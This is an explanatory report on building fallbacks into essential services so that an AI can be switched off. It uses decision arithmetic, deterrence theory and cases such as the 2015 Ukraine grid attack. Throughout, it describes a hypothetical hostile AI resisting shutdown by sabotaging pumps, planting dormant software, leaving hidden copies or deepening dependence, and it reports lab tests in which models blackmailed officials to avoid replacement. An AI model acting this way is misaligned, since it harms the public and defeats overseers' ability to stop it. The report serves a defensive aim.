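# Designing infrastructure so that an AI can be switched off without being able to hold essential services hostage

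## How could switching off an AI be held hostage?

Essential services are the ones people cannot go without for long, such as electricity, clean water, hospital care and payments. Their operators rely on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Some operators now add artificial intelligence (AI) to these systems. If the AI begins to behave dangerously, the obvious remedy is to switch it off, but by then the service may depend on it. A grid operator who expects switching it off to cause a blackout within the hour has a strong reason to wait, which leaves the dangerous AI running.

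Engineers can weaken that reason to leave the AI on by giving the service a fallback in advance, which is any way of keeping it going without the AI, perhaps at a lower level. The fallback could be staff who can work the pumps by hand, or a simple conventional controller that takes over when the AI stops responding. With a fallback, switching off the AI disrupts the service less, so somebody is more likely to do it, though the AI itself is no safer.

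### Harm from absence and harm from retaliation

Suppose an AI schedules the pumps of a city waterworks. If the city switches it off and nobody remembers how to set the schedule, pressure falls and taps run dry in the higher districts. This is withdrawal loss, the harm caused when people switch off an AI and the services that relied on it stop or get worse. Nobody has to intend it, and the same thing would happen if the AI had behaved perfectly and its supplier had gone bankrupt.

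Now suppose the AI detects the plan to disconnect it and runs the pumps until they burn out, or that months earlier it planted software that will do so once the AI stops checking in. This is retaliatory damage, meaning harm that the AI causes, or has arranged in advance, because people are switching it off. It requires an AI that resists shutdown and has access to something worth damaging.

The two can overlap. A hostile AI would not need to threaten anyone if people were frightened enough of the outage that would follow its removal, and it could deepen the dependence on purpose, for instance by recommending that the plant scrap its old control panels. The outage would still be withdrawal loss, because it would result from the AI's absence, and the same remedies would work. The distinction also matters for evidence, because blackouts and equipment failures can show what happens when a service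 loses something it relied on, but they reveal little about what a machine would do to prevent its own removal.

The potential for either harm depends heavily on how the operator has connected the AI to the equipment. In advisory use, the AI recommends an action and a person or conventional controller carries it out. In closed-loop control, the AI's output acts on the equipment directly, with no person approving each step. At the waterworks, an advisory AI would show a proposed pump schedule on a screen and the shift engineer would enter it. If the AI were switched off, the engineer would still have the controls and be used to operating them, though the schedules might be worse and use more electricity. Under closed-loop control, the engineer may not have set a schedule in years, and the plant may have no other working way to control the pumps. A closed-loop AI could also retaliate through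 the pumps directly, whereas an advisory AI could do so only if somebody followed its bad advice.

In practice, the line is less firm. If an engineer approves four hundred recommendations a day without reading them, the system is effectively a closed loop with a delay. Speed can also weaken human control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, says control can be lost accidentally when many AI systems interact faster than people can oversee them. He proposes mandatory human checkpoints as one remedy, but these only help where the process can wait for a human.

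### The decision rule

An operator or a government deciding whether to switch off is making a comparison. Switching off makes sense when

H > W + pR

Here H is the expected harm of leaving the AI on, W is the withdrawal loss, R is the retaliatory damage, and p is the chance that the shutdown triggers R. W is not multiplied by a probability because it follows from the shutdown itself. R includes only damage that the shutdown provokes. If the AI would have wrecked the pumps next month anyway, that damage counts in H, as a reason to shut the AI down.

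W is the sum of the losses in each stretch of time until full service returns. The loss in each stretch is the loss per hour when the service is fully down, times the share of the service that no fallback covers, times the hours until better cover arrives.

In this example with invented figures, a service worth $20 million an hour goes down for 48 hours when its operator switches off the AI behind it. With no fallback, W is 20 × 48, or $960 million. If a fallback starts after two hours and restores 80% of the service, the first two hours cost $40 million and the other 46 cost $4 million each, or $184 million, so W is $224 million. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the AI retaliates (p = 0.1), and retaliation would do $5 billion of damage, pR is $500 million with or without the fallback.

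| | W | pR | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | $960m | $500m | $1,460m |
| 80% restored after 2 hours | $224m | $500m | $724m |

An operator would switch off an AI with an expected harm of $1 billion if the fallback were in place, but would otherwise leave it running. The fallback halves the bar for switching off, entirely by reducing W. If R had been $50 billion, the same fallback would have lowered the bar only from $5.96 billion to $5.22 billion, about an eighth, because fallbacks don't reduce pR. Reducing pR takes other measures, chiefly limits on what the AI can reach.

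By the same arithmetic, further spending on the fallback would reduce losses more by widening its coverage than by starting it sooner. Most of the remaining $224 million loss comes from the fifth of the service that stays down for two days, and little comes from the two-hour gap. Raising coverage from 80% to 90% would save $92 million, while starting the fallback an hour sooner would save $16 million. The ranking could easily reverse for a service where the first minutes of an interruption do most of the harm, because real losses do not accumulate at a flat hourly rate. A hospital on batteries, for example, may lose almost nothing at first and then a great deal at once. The estimate also counts losses in dollars, which are a poor unit for deaths.

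An outage could last much longer than planned. Gruetzemacher points out that authorities who have contained a hostile AI cannot safely lift their measures until they have removed it entirely, since lifting them early would undo the containment. He also describes how a capable system might leave dormant copies of itself that would have to be found. An outage planned for two days could run for ten, which in the illustration would put W at $4.8 billion with no fallback and $992 million with one.

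### Punishment and denial

Strategists worked out the logic of such threats during the Cold War. To deter someone is to persuade them not to act by making them expect to lose more than they gain. In a January 1959 monograph, the political scientist Glenn Snyder divided deterrence into two kinds. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the other side if it acts, while deterrence by denial convinces it that acting would gain it nothing. *Cyber Resilience as a Deterrence Strategy* (Hammer, Miller and Uribe, 2020), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, quotes Snyder's definition of denial as the "capability to deny the other party any gains from the move". Snyder examined how deterrence relates to defence in his book *Deterrence and Defense* (1961).

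When an AI resists shutdown, the humans are the ones being deterred, and the threat of retaliatory damage is punishment in Snyder's sense. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that inflicting suffering gains nothing directly and works only by making people behave so as to avoid it. Burnt-out pumps are of no use to an AI that is already off, so the threat helps it only before shutdown, and only if the operators know of the threat and believe it. Withdrawal loss, by contrast, deters them without any announcement, and nobody doubts that it will come.

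A formula by the political scientist Alexander George, which Yamashita reproduces in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, makes a useful comparison with the decision rule. On George's account deterrence is likely to succeed when the would-be attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability of retaliation, C the attacker's cost, R the damage the attacker expects to suffer and B the benefit of attacking. Put the operator in the attacker's place, and B becomes the harm avoided by switching off. Two things then change. George multiplies the cost by p, whereas withdrawal loss arrives whether or not the AI retaliates. He also multiplies the benefit by (1 − p), as if retaliation wiped out the gain. An operator who switches off an AI and suffers for it has still switched it off, unless the damage is of a kind that forces a restart.

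Yamashita, following Snyder, also compares the two kinds of deterrence. Punishment is generally less likely to be carried out than denial, but it does more damage, and that damage is harder to estimate in advance. Much of this applies to AI as well. An operator can estimate the damage from an outage from experience, while any figure for R is close to a guess. However, the reason punishment is unlikely applies less well. Nuclear powers hesitate to punish partly because the other side can strike back, and fear of retaliation may not restrain an AI that will be switched off anyway.

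Fallbacks are a form of denial from the human side, because holding the water supply hostage gains the AI nothing if water keeps flowing with the AI disconnected. Hammer and colleagues similarly describe resilience as keeping the consequences of an attack small, operating through it and recovering afterwards, and they add that resilience deters only if the defender signals or demonstrates it. A backup that nobody has seen working will still cut W when it is needed, but it cannot influence anyone's calculations before then, including a nervous minister's.

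A fallback lowers W as a matter of arithmetic, but the idea that it would discourage a hostile AI from making threats is a conjecture by analogy with human attackers. Hammer and colleagues had human attackers in mind, who have limited time and money and would rather pick an easier target. They cite the observation that even terrorists who are ready to die are reluctant to die in a futile attack. But they also note that denial suits conflicts where the stakes are less than existential, and permanent shutdown is presumably existential for an AI that gives weight to its own continuation.

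### Where the argument comes from

The fear of being unable to turn machines off is older than computers. Gruetzemacher traces the wider worry about losing control of intelligent machines to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing cited in 1951. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought a more specific claim to a large audience in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He argued that people will become unable to turn machines off because they depend on them, even if the machines never revolt.

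Joy quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned who wrote it only after reading it. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski expected people to drift into dependence on machines, rather than willingly hand them power or have it seized. People would let machines make more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions needed to keep society running became too complex for people to make. By then, people would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

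This argument concerns only withdrawal loss, and Kaczynski assumes, without defending the claim, that people would keep no other way of running things. A society that used its machines' better decisions but maintained a cruder backup system would lose efficiency, perhaps a lot, when it switched the machines off, but it would not die. Drift makes such a backup less likely to survive neglect and budget cuts, but a society could still maintain one.

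*Can't we just unplug it?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, added retaliation to the discussion. It followed a visit to the UK's foreign ministry, where officials had asked roughly that question. The post lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. Dependence corresponds to withdrawal loss. Defence corresponds to retaliatory damage, and covers weapons, cyber capabilities, propaganda and legal protection, which a system might use at once or hold in reserve as a deterrent. To address dependence, the post suggests avoiding reliance on unproven systems or building the capacity to relieve the collateral harm of a shutdown. It finds no obvious technical remedy for defence, and instead suggests better security around weapons and detection of new pathogens.

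The same post asks who the "we" is that intends to do the unplugging, which reveals a gap in the decision rule. H, W and R are totals for everyone, but the people who can switch the AI off bear only part of each. Those who would lose a livelihood or a comfort have a reason to fight the shutdown even when the totals favour it. If an outage would harm a water company but leaving the AI on would harm strangers, the company will set its threshold for shutdown far too high. A good fallback also helps here, because it leaves fewer people with anything to lose. The post's writer expected the earliest trouble to come from this sort of collateral harm, and thought emotional attachment to AI systems might matter as much as economic need.

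Gruetzemacher turned these concerns into an emergency plan with three classes of response. Class 0 is confined to a single data centre. Class 1 restricts networks and computing on a larger scale. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, which would probably affect billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. The threshold for using each class should be roughly proportional to the damage it would cause, so reducing the damage also lowers the threshold. His main argument for resilience is that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown when it is needed if they know the harm will be manageable. He also expects resilience to help deter an AI from trying to take control, because the AI would have to account for a shutdown that people might actually carry out.

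The argument is plausible, though Gruetzemacher gives no examples of leaders who hesitated over a shutdown and then changed their minds because a backup existed. He also means something broader than W. His measures cut off power and networks in order to stop an AI, so they hurt services that never used AI. How drastic such measures need to be depends on where the AI is running. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centres. For one that has spread across personal computers, they list last resorts such as switching off parts of the electricity grid, and say it is unclear whether even that is feasible. Hand-operated pumps would help in both situations, but in a grid shutdown they would also need their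 own source of power.

### How likely is the hostile case?

Laboratory tests give some reason to take retaliation seriously. In 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported that models from every developer tested had, in at least some fictional scenarios, blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Fortune (2025) noted that the tests deliberately narrowed the models' choices. By May 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic's newer models had stopped blackmailing in this test, though the company still considered the problem unsolved. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described other failures in leading models, including sabotaged code. Blackmailing an official is very different from holding a water supply hostage. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had seen no such behaviour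 in real deployments, which would include threats to infrastructure, but that statement covers only the period up to then.

Others think a hostile AI is the wrong thing to plan around. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They argue that drastic interventions premised on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence would make things much worse. They present their view as the median outcome, not a certainty, and they too recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risk. In the decision rule, their view puts p close to zero, so a fallback removes a larger share of the bar. With no retaliation, the fallback in the illustration cuts the bar by 77%, from $960 million to $224 million. An operator might need it for ordinary reasons,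 such as a faulty update or a supplier that closes.

Narayanan's slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, advise policymakers both to improve resilience and to promote the diffusion of AI through the economy. These aims can conflict, because diffusion raises W wherever a service comes to depend on the AI and lets its older methods lapse. They are compatible only if somebody maintains the older methods, or builds new ones, about as fast as services adopt the AI.

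## How much does infrastructure depend on AI now, and what happened when AI was withdrawn?

In the decision rule, withdrawal loss (W) grows with the share of a service that no fallback covers. In 2026 that share still looks small for most essential services, because the AI in them mostly advises people who could do the same work without it, though more slowly or less well. The evidence is patchy. Adoption surveys usually count the firms that use AI, so a water company whose staff draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI to control its pumps.

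Infrastructure operators may not know how much they depend on AI. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, warn that infrastructure organisations are adopting AI faster than they are learning to check it. This leaves room for what the review calls shadow AI, tools that staff use without approval or any record. Operators cannot plan a fallback for these tools if they do not know staff are using them.

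### Where AI sits in a control system

Engineers usually describe an industrial control system in layers. Field devices, such as sensors, valves and circuit breakers, are at the bottom. Above them, local controllers read the sensors and operate the equipment by fixed rules, often many times a second. A supervisory system gathers readings from the whole site and lets control-room staff change settings. The business network at the top handles planning, maintenance records and email.

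The two kinds of AI that matter here are machine learning, which finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict or classify, and language models, the technology behind chatbots, which read and write text and computer code. A waterworks would typically use them as follows.

| Layer | Its job | Typical AI | Effect of switching the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field device | Measures pressure, opens a valve | Little, apart from some cameras and smart sensors | Staff lose some readings |
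| Local controller | Holds pressure at a set level | Rarely any | Controller carries on |
| Supervisory system | Shows staff the site, sends new settings | Machine learning that forecasts demand, spots faults and proposes or sends settings | Staff choose the settings |
| Business network | Plans work, stores manuals | Language models that search manuals, summarise incidents and write code | Staff do this by hand |

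Local controllers have to respond quickly and in the same way every time, which suits fixed rules far better than a language model. Most AI therefore works at a level above them, and a controller that loses contact with it can usually hold the last setting it received. How long that setting stays suitable depends on the process. If an AI set water pumps for demand at three in the morning and then stopped responding, somebody would have to choose a new setting by breakfast, when water use rises.

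### What AI does in five sectors

Power grids have to match generation to demand at every moment. Grid operators use machine learning to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, which helps them decide which power stations to run. This use is mostly advisory. Without these forecasts, operators could maintain supply by returning to older statistical methods and keeping more spare generation ready, which costs money. Large batteries are closer to closed-loop control, since software often controls when they charge and discharge.

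Language models create a less visible kind of dependence. Thapa and colleagues imagine a transmission company whose AI assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident reports and notes about the grid. An attacker corrupts one of those documents, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. This scenario does not require any connection between the AI and the circuit breakers. If such an assistant were switched off, the breakers would still work, but the operator would take longer to find the right procedure. That delay would matter most in an emergency, which is also when somebody is most likely to want the assistant off.

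Water companies use machine learning to predict demand, find leaks and propose pump schedules or chemical doses, and in some plants the software sends the settings itself. Because tanks and reservoirs store water, a utility may have hours to take over from the AI, longer than an electricity operator would have. In hospitals, AI picks out suspicious scans, drafts notes from recorded consultations and warns that a patient may be getting worse. A clinician normally makes the decision, so losing the AI would lengthen queues and perhaps cause missed warnings before it closed any wards. Both sectors would lose this ability to keep running without AI if they cut the staff who used to do the work.

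Some of the clearest growth in AI use in these sectors is in protecting software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to the company's strongest models for finding security flaws. It began in early April 2026 with roughly 50 partners, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June. Aviatrix, a security vendor, lists power, water, healthcare and communications among the sectors the expansion covers. According to TechInformed, partners use the models to write patches, simulate attacks and automate threat detection. The number of partners roughly quadrupled in two months, but pumps and breakers would keep working if those partners lost access to the models.

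US air traffic control is a recent example of advisory AI in transport. On 10 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended a planning system called SMART to all 22 of its regional control centres. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather and controller staffing, and recommends routes and schedules. Controllers can accept or reject its recommendations (Barrientos, *Three Days After Expanding Its SMART Planning Platform Nationwide*).

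Three days later, the FAA halted departures across the country for more than four hours. People immediately suspected SMART, but *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reported that evening that officials had ruled it out. In December, the FAA told Congress that a contractor had installed a router badly at a site in Arkansas, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*. Nobody had noticed a defect in the main fibre-optic line, and the installation flooded the backup copper line with traffic. The disruption reached 17 of the 22 centres and contributed to more than 18,000 cancelled flights over three days.

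This was a conventional equipment failure, so it isn't evidence of what happens when an AI is withdrawn, but it is a useful comparison with SMART because both systems served the same airspace. A router installation stopped departures nationwide because controllers had no other source of data they could trust. Losing SMART, a far more sophisticated system, would probably have caused only some extra delay. W depends on whether anything else can do a component's job, and has little to do with how sophisticated the component is.

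Finance has better figures on AI use than the other sectors, but they are ageing. In November 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, published their third survey of AI in the industry. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that about three quarters of firms were already using AI and another tenth planned to within three years. Foundation models, large general-purpose systems that include language models, made up about a sixth of uses. Most uses involved some automated decision-making, but only a small fraction were fully autonomous. Shelby still relied on these figures in July 2026, while describing AI's spread into credit decisions, transaction monitoring and trading. The figures are best treated as minimums after two years of rapid progress in AI.

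Closed-loop use is also easier to picture in finance than in a hospital. A bank has a fraction of a second to decide whether a card payment looks fraudulent, which is too little time for a person to approve each one. If the bank lost the AI that makes these decisions, it could fall back on simpler rules, let more fraud through or refuse more honest customers. Any of these would allow at least some payments to continue, but the bank would have to set up its choice in advance.

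### The removal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government created something close to a natural experiment. On 9 June Anthropic had released a new model in two forms. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Anthropic received an order at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and a second model for everybody. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the legal power to halt AI, cites a news report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The government was concerned about a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards,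 but Anthropic considered the problem minor. The order came during what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as a bitter four-month standoff between the company and the administration.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, roughly 100 of them according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, nearly 19 days after it was withdrawn. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

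Developers who had been testing Fable 5 went back to Anthropic's earlier Opus models or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web called the drop in quality significant for coding-heavy work, and Axios called the episode "deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. The losses were real but limited to quality and time.

The effect on Glasswing partners is harder to judge. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reported that defenders of critical infrastructure lost the model's help in detecting threats and finding flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws that had prompted the order, which suggests that partners had substitutes for routine work. Anthropic also claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, so the hardest work presumably suffered. Anthropic had a commercial interest in both claims.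 A flaw that nobody found in June does no harm until an attacker uses it, so some of the harm might appear months later or never.

Under the decision rule, even a modest expected harm from leaving the models on would have justified the order, because W was small and retaliation was not expected. Anthropic objected that the harm did not reach even that level. The officials who gave the order bore little of W, which fell on developers and Glasswing partners.

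We can learn much less from this case about withdrawing an AI that has run something for years. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* judged the immediate impact limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. That was too short a time for anyone to dismiss night staff or remove control panels. Anthropic's other models also stayed available throughout, so most users lost only the newest model and could switch to a slightly older one.

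Many businesses also have alternatives to a single supplier. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites a survey by the investment firm a16z, which found that 81% of enterprises were running three or more families of AI model in 2026, though the article gives two contradictory accounts of the rise since 2025. Enterprises with several models may still be unable to swap one for another in a working process, and the survey may not describe utilities. Contractors are also building AI deeper into older systems. Anthropic has announced an alliance with DXC Technology, a large IT services company, to put its Claude models into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Removing a model from those systems could take much longer than switching chatbots.

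Switching models can hide part of the loss. Shelby points out that an AI can keep answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse, and that monitoring designed to catch outages will miss this. Shelby's example is a credit model whose decisions drift as a lender takes on a new kind of customer, but a hurried swap to a weaker model could have the same effect. Gartner advised customers to decide for themselves which work could move, rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to an older model, and to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality. It warned that processes might "fail back" to humans if the model had been used specifically for its advanced abilities. Even the restored Fable 5 was a little worse for some purposes, because Anthropic's new filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

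More cases of AI being withdrawn would help, but people seldom stop a harmful AI. Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no instance of the AI being stopped in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening.

### When AI services fail on their own

A second supplier works as a fallback only if its service is running when the first one fails. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all failed at the same time (Schoon, 2026, *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*). Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States. Some users also had trouble with Google's Gemini, according to Kapoor (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok down for several users globally*.

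Complaint counts are a poor measure of harm, and most of these users probably lost only a chatbot for part of a day. The timing of the failures is more troubling, because a company with contracts for three model families, which would have coped easily with the June withdrawal, could have found all three unavailable at once. If a single fault caused the failures, this was a common-cause failure, meaning that one event or shared weakness disabled both the main system and its backup. The lesson is milder if the timing was chance, but another company's AI would still have been unavailable as a fallback that day.

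Claude failed twice more on 13 November, some hours before the FAA's ground stop. In the morning, by Coordinated Universal Time, users had trouble logging in for about two hours. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* describes a broader fault that afternoon, which lasted about two and a half hours and also affected the connection through which other companies' software uses the model. The afternoon fault is more relevant to infrastructure because a person who cannot log in knows it immediately and can do something else, while software that gets no answer can only do what its programmers planned, if they planned for it. Some services could tolerate a fault that long, such as a waterworks with full tanks, but a bank screening card payments needs each answer in under two seconds.

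Outages like these come without warning, which makes them a harsher test than a planned shutdown. But they are much gentler in another respect, because staff expect the service to return and can put work aside to catch up later. Staff cannot do this if people have switched the AI off because it is dangerous and do not intend to switch it back on.

### Damage to services that do not rely on AI

In November 2026, within days of the ground stop, failures hit Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase's banking services, Apple and the internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Officials mostly blamed faulty updates and misconfigured systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). But *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News he believed "SI",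 or super intelligence, was behind the failures. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford University, told the Los Angeles Times that it seemed very unlikely the failures had a common agent behind them, but that nobody could rule it out.

A more specific explanation is that AI caused the trouble indirectly. Bank executives and NSA sources reportedly told Congress that AI was finding so many security flaws that organisations rushed out too many fixes at once and overwhelmed their own systems. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats this claim from another outlet's account of what those sources said, so it doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

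If the explanation is right, the failures were not cases of AI being withdrawn, and switching off any one AI would not have prevented them. They would still be relevant to W, because a company that needs AI to find and repair flaws before attackers' AI finds them cannot go without it for long. An electricity company that gave up its model would keep the power on that day, but its systems would become easier to attack with each week it fell behind on repairs.

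## Can people run essential services by hand?

The oldest fallback is manual operation, in which people run equipment themselves, on site or from a control room, without the usual automation. E&E News reported that after a 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, Tom Fanning, chief executive of the US utility Southern Company, said the electricity industry could operate manually because "we used to do it". Whether a service still can depends on its equipment, its staff and how quickly things go wrong when nobody is in control.

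### What manual operation needs

Suppose a waterworks has switched off the AI that sets its pumps, along with the supervisory system that carried the AI's commands. The staff now need equipment they can operate directly, such as a valve with a handwheel or a pump with a start button on its own panel. They can't use a valve that opens only on a digital command. They also need readings that don't pass through the disabled system, such as those from a pressure gauge on the pipe. Screens in the control room may be blank, or may show false figures if the AI has tampered with them. The procedures should be on paper, because the electronic copies may be on a computer that is off.

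Running services by hand also requires enough trained staff. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one person at a site around the clock takes a little over four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A utility with 50 unattended pumping stations would need about 210 people to keep one at each. It would need far fewer if crews drove from site to site, provided that the equipment can safely stay at one setting for hours. Either way, staff need to practise the work, because people lose skills they don't use.

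### The time test

People must also be able to act before the harm begins. Manual operation passes this time test when

margin ÷ rate of change > time to notice + diagnose + travel + act

The margin is the distance between the present state of the process and the point at which harm starts.

If a town's pumps stop when its reservoir holds 6,000 cubic metres of water above the level at which the higher districts lose pressure, and the town draws 500 cubic metres an hour, staff have 12 hours to restore the flow. If they take half an hour to notice the failure, an hour to work out the cause, an hour and a half to drive to the site and an hour to start the pumps by hand, they finish with eight hours to spare. With only 1,500 cubic metres above that level, they would have three hours, and the higher districts would lose pressure an hour before the pumps restarted.

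An electricity grid gives people much less time to react. European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz, which drops when demand exceeds generation. Suppose that a large power station fails, the frequency falls by half a hertz per second, and equipment starts to disconnect itself at one hertz below normal. An operator already at the controls would have two seconds, barely enough to read the alarm, and hiring more operators would not help.

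Extra staff do help when the work is spread over many sites. If ten crews must visit 50 substations and each visit takes an hour, including the drive, the last customers wait five hours. Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a utility with staff in one small region than for one scattered across several states.

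People are considerably more likely to take over successfully if the shutdown is planned. The waterworks can fill its reservoir and post crews at the pumps before it disconnects the AI, which gives people more time before the water runs out and removes most of the delay in taking over. A hostile AI could let the reservoir run low, or hide the falling level so that people notice late. It might also recognise that the waterworks is preparing to shut it down.

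### Restoring power in Ukraine

The attack on Ukraine's power grid is the best-documented case of crews restoring an essential service by hand while attackers tried to stop them. On 23 December 2015, the attackers took control of three electricity distribution companies' systems and opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

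The attackers had also planned ways to hinder the response. They corrupted the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. They also wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off and flooded a call centre with bogus calls. The operators took their supervisory systems offline, which left them less able to monitor the network, and sent engineers to the substations. Power was back within six hours. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, the attackers disconnected 30 substations from about 3:35pm, and all 80,000 affected customers had electricity again by 6:56pm, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation.

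The crews succeeded largely because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls and the engineers knew where to find the tripped breakers. The task also suited manual work. A breaker generally stays closed once somebody closes it, so a crew can move on to the next site. The engineers also did not have to act within seconds, because the blackout had already happened and each hour of delay increased the losses but did not make it impossible to restore power.

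More than two months later, the companies were still running substations by hand. Attackers had disabled the communication devices at 16 of them, according to a *Wired* article by Kim Zetter that Low (2016) reproduced in *Implications of the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid*. Keeping one person at each of those 16 around the clock would take about 67 staff by the arithmetic above, though the companies may have used crews that travelled between substations.

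SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rated the effect on the power system as low because the outage was short and affected only a small share of Ukraine's consumers. Restoring power by hand across a whole country would need many more crews at once.

This case is more informative about an AI that resists shutdown than an ordinary blackout is, because the attackers deliberately obstructed the recovery. Robert Lee, one of the investigators, told Zetter that they could also have physically destroyed substation equipment and probably meant the attack as a message. An AI trying to make its removal unbearable might damage more than the communication devices, and a person can't close a breaker that has burned out. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, advises operators to plan for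 a control system that is actively working against safe operation. They would need to make a similar assumption about a hostile AI.

### A manual control that would not move

Some manual controls work only in normal conditions. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people (Africanews, *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737*, 2022). The automation involved, a function called MCAS, was conventional software, not AI.

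The angle of the horizontal part of a 737's tail helps determine whether the nose rises or falls. An electric motor normally moves it, but pilots can also turn a wheel in the cockpit. On this flight a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS repeatedly used the motor to push it down. With the motor switched off, the captain asked the first officer to try the wheel. According to Aviation Safety Network, he strained at it for some seconds and reported that it was not working. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, about 630 kilometres an hour, the air pressed on the tail too hard for him to turn the wheel. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that investigators later concluded the wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots if the tail was at least 2.5 degrees out of position.

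The crew then switched the motor back on. MCAS was still receiving the false reading and pushed the nose down one last time.

Training material from the early 1980s taught pilots a way round this problem, a "roller coaster" technique for relieving the load on the controls, according to The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations*. The modern manual mentioned that pilots might need to relieve the load but gave no detailed guidance. The technique probably would not have saved this flight so close to the ground, but a written procedure is of little use in any emergency if it leaves out the difficult part.

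The wheel failed because of the state the automation had left the aircraft in. The same could happen in a waterworks. A worker who can easily turn a large valve in a test may be unable to move it against full pressure, and an AI that controls the pumps could create that pressure by mistake or on purpose. Operators therefore need to take over early and to check that their manual controls work under the worst loads they are likely to meet. When a fallback fails, people may also switch a dangerous system back on, as the crew finally did, because they have nothing else to try. They then suffer both the interruption and the harm they were trying to avoid.

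### Does more automation remove the option?

Automated services can keep manual control. The Ukrainian companies were fairly automated, and SANS and E-ISAC thought this made them interesting targets because it let the attackers open breakers remotely at many substations. But the companies had added the automation to equipment that people could still operate by hand. A company loses that option if it builds new sites without local controls, removes existing controls, or lays off the crews who can use them.

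Some operators may already be unable to run their systems by hand. Experts told Zetter in 2016 that many control systems on the US grid had no manual backup, so restoring power there could be much harder than in Ukraine. They gave no count, and the claim is now ten years old, so it doesn't establish how much of today's grid lacks manual backup. In 2015, Michael Assante, another of the Ukraine investigators, and two colleagues argued for putting more people and non-programmable controls on the most vital parts of the grid. One of the three remembered a worker who used to sleep at the substation and would change a setting when told to.

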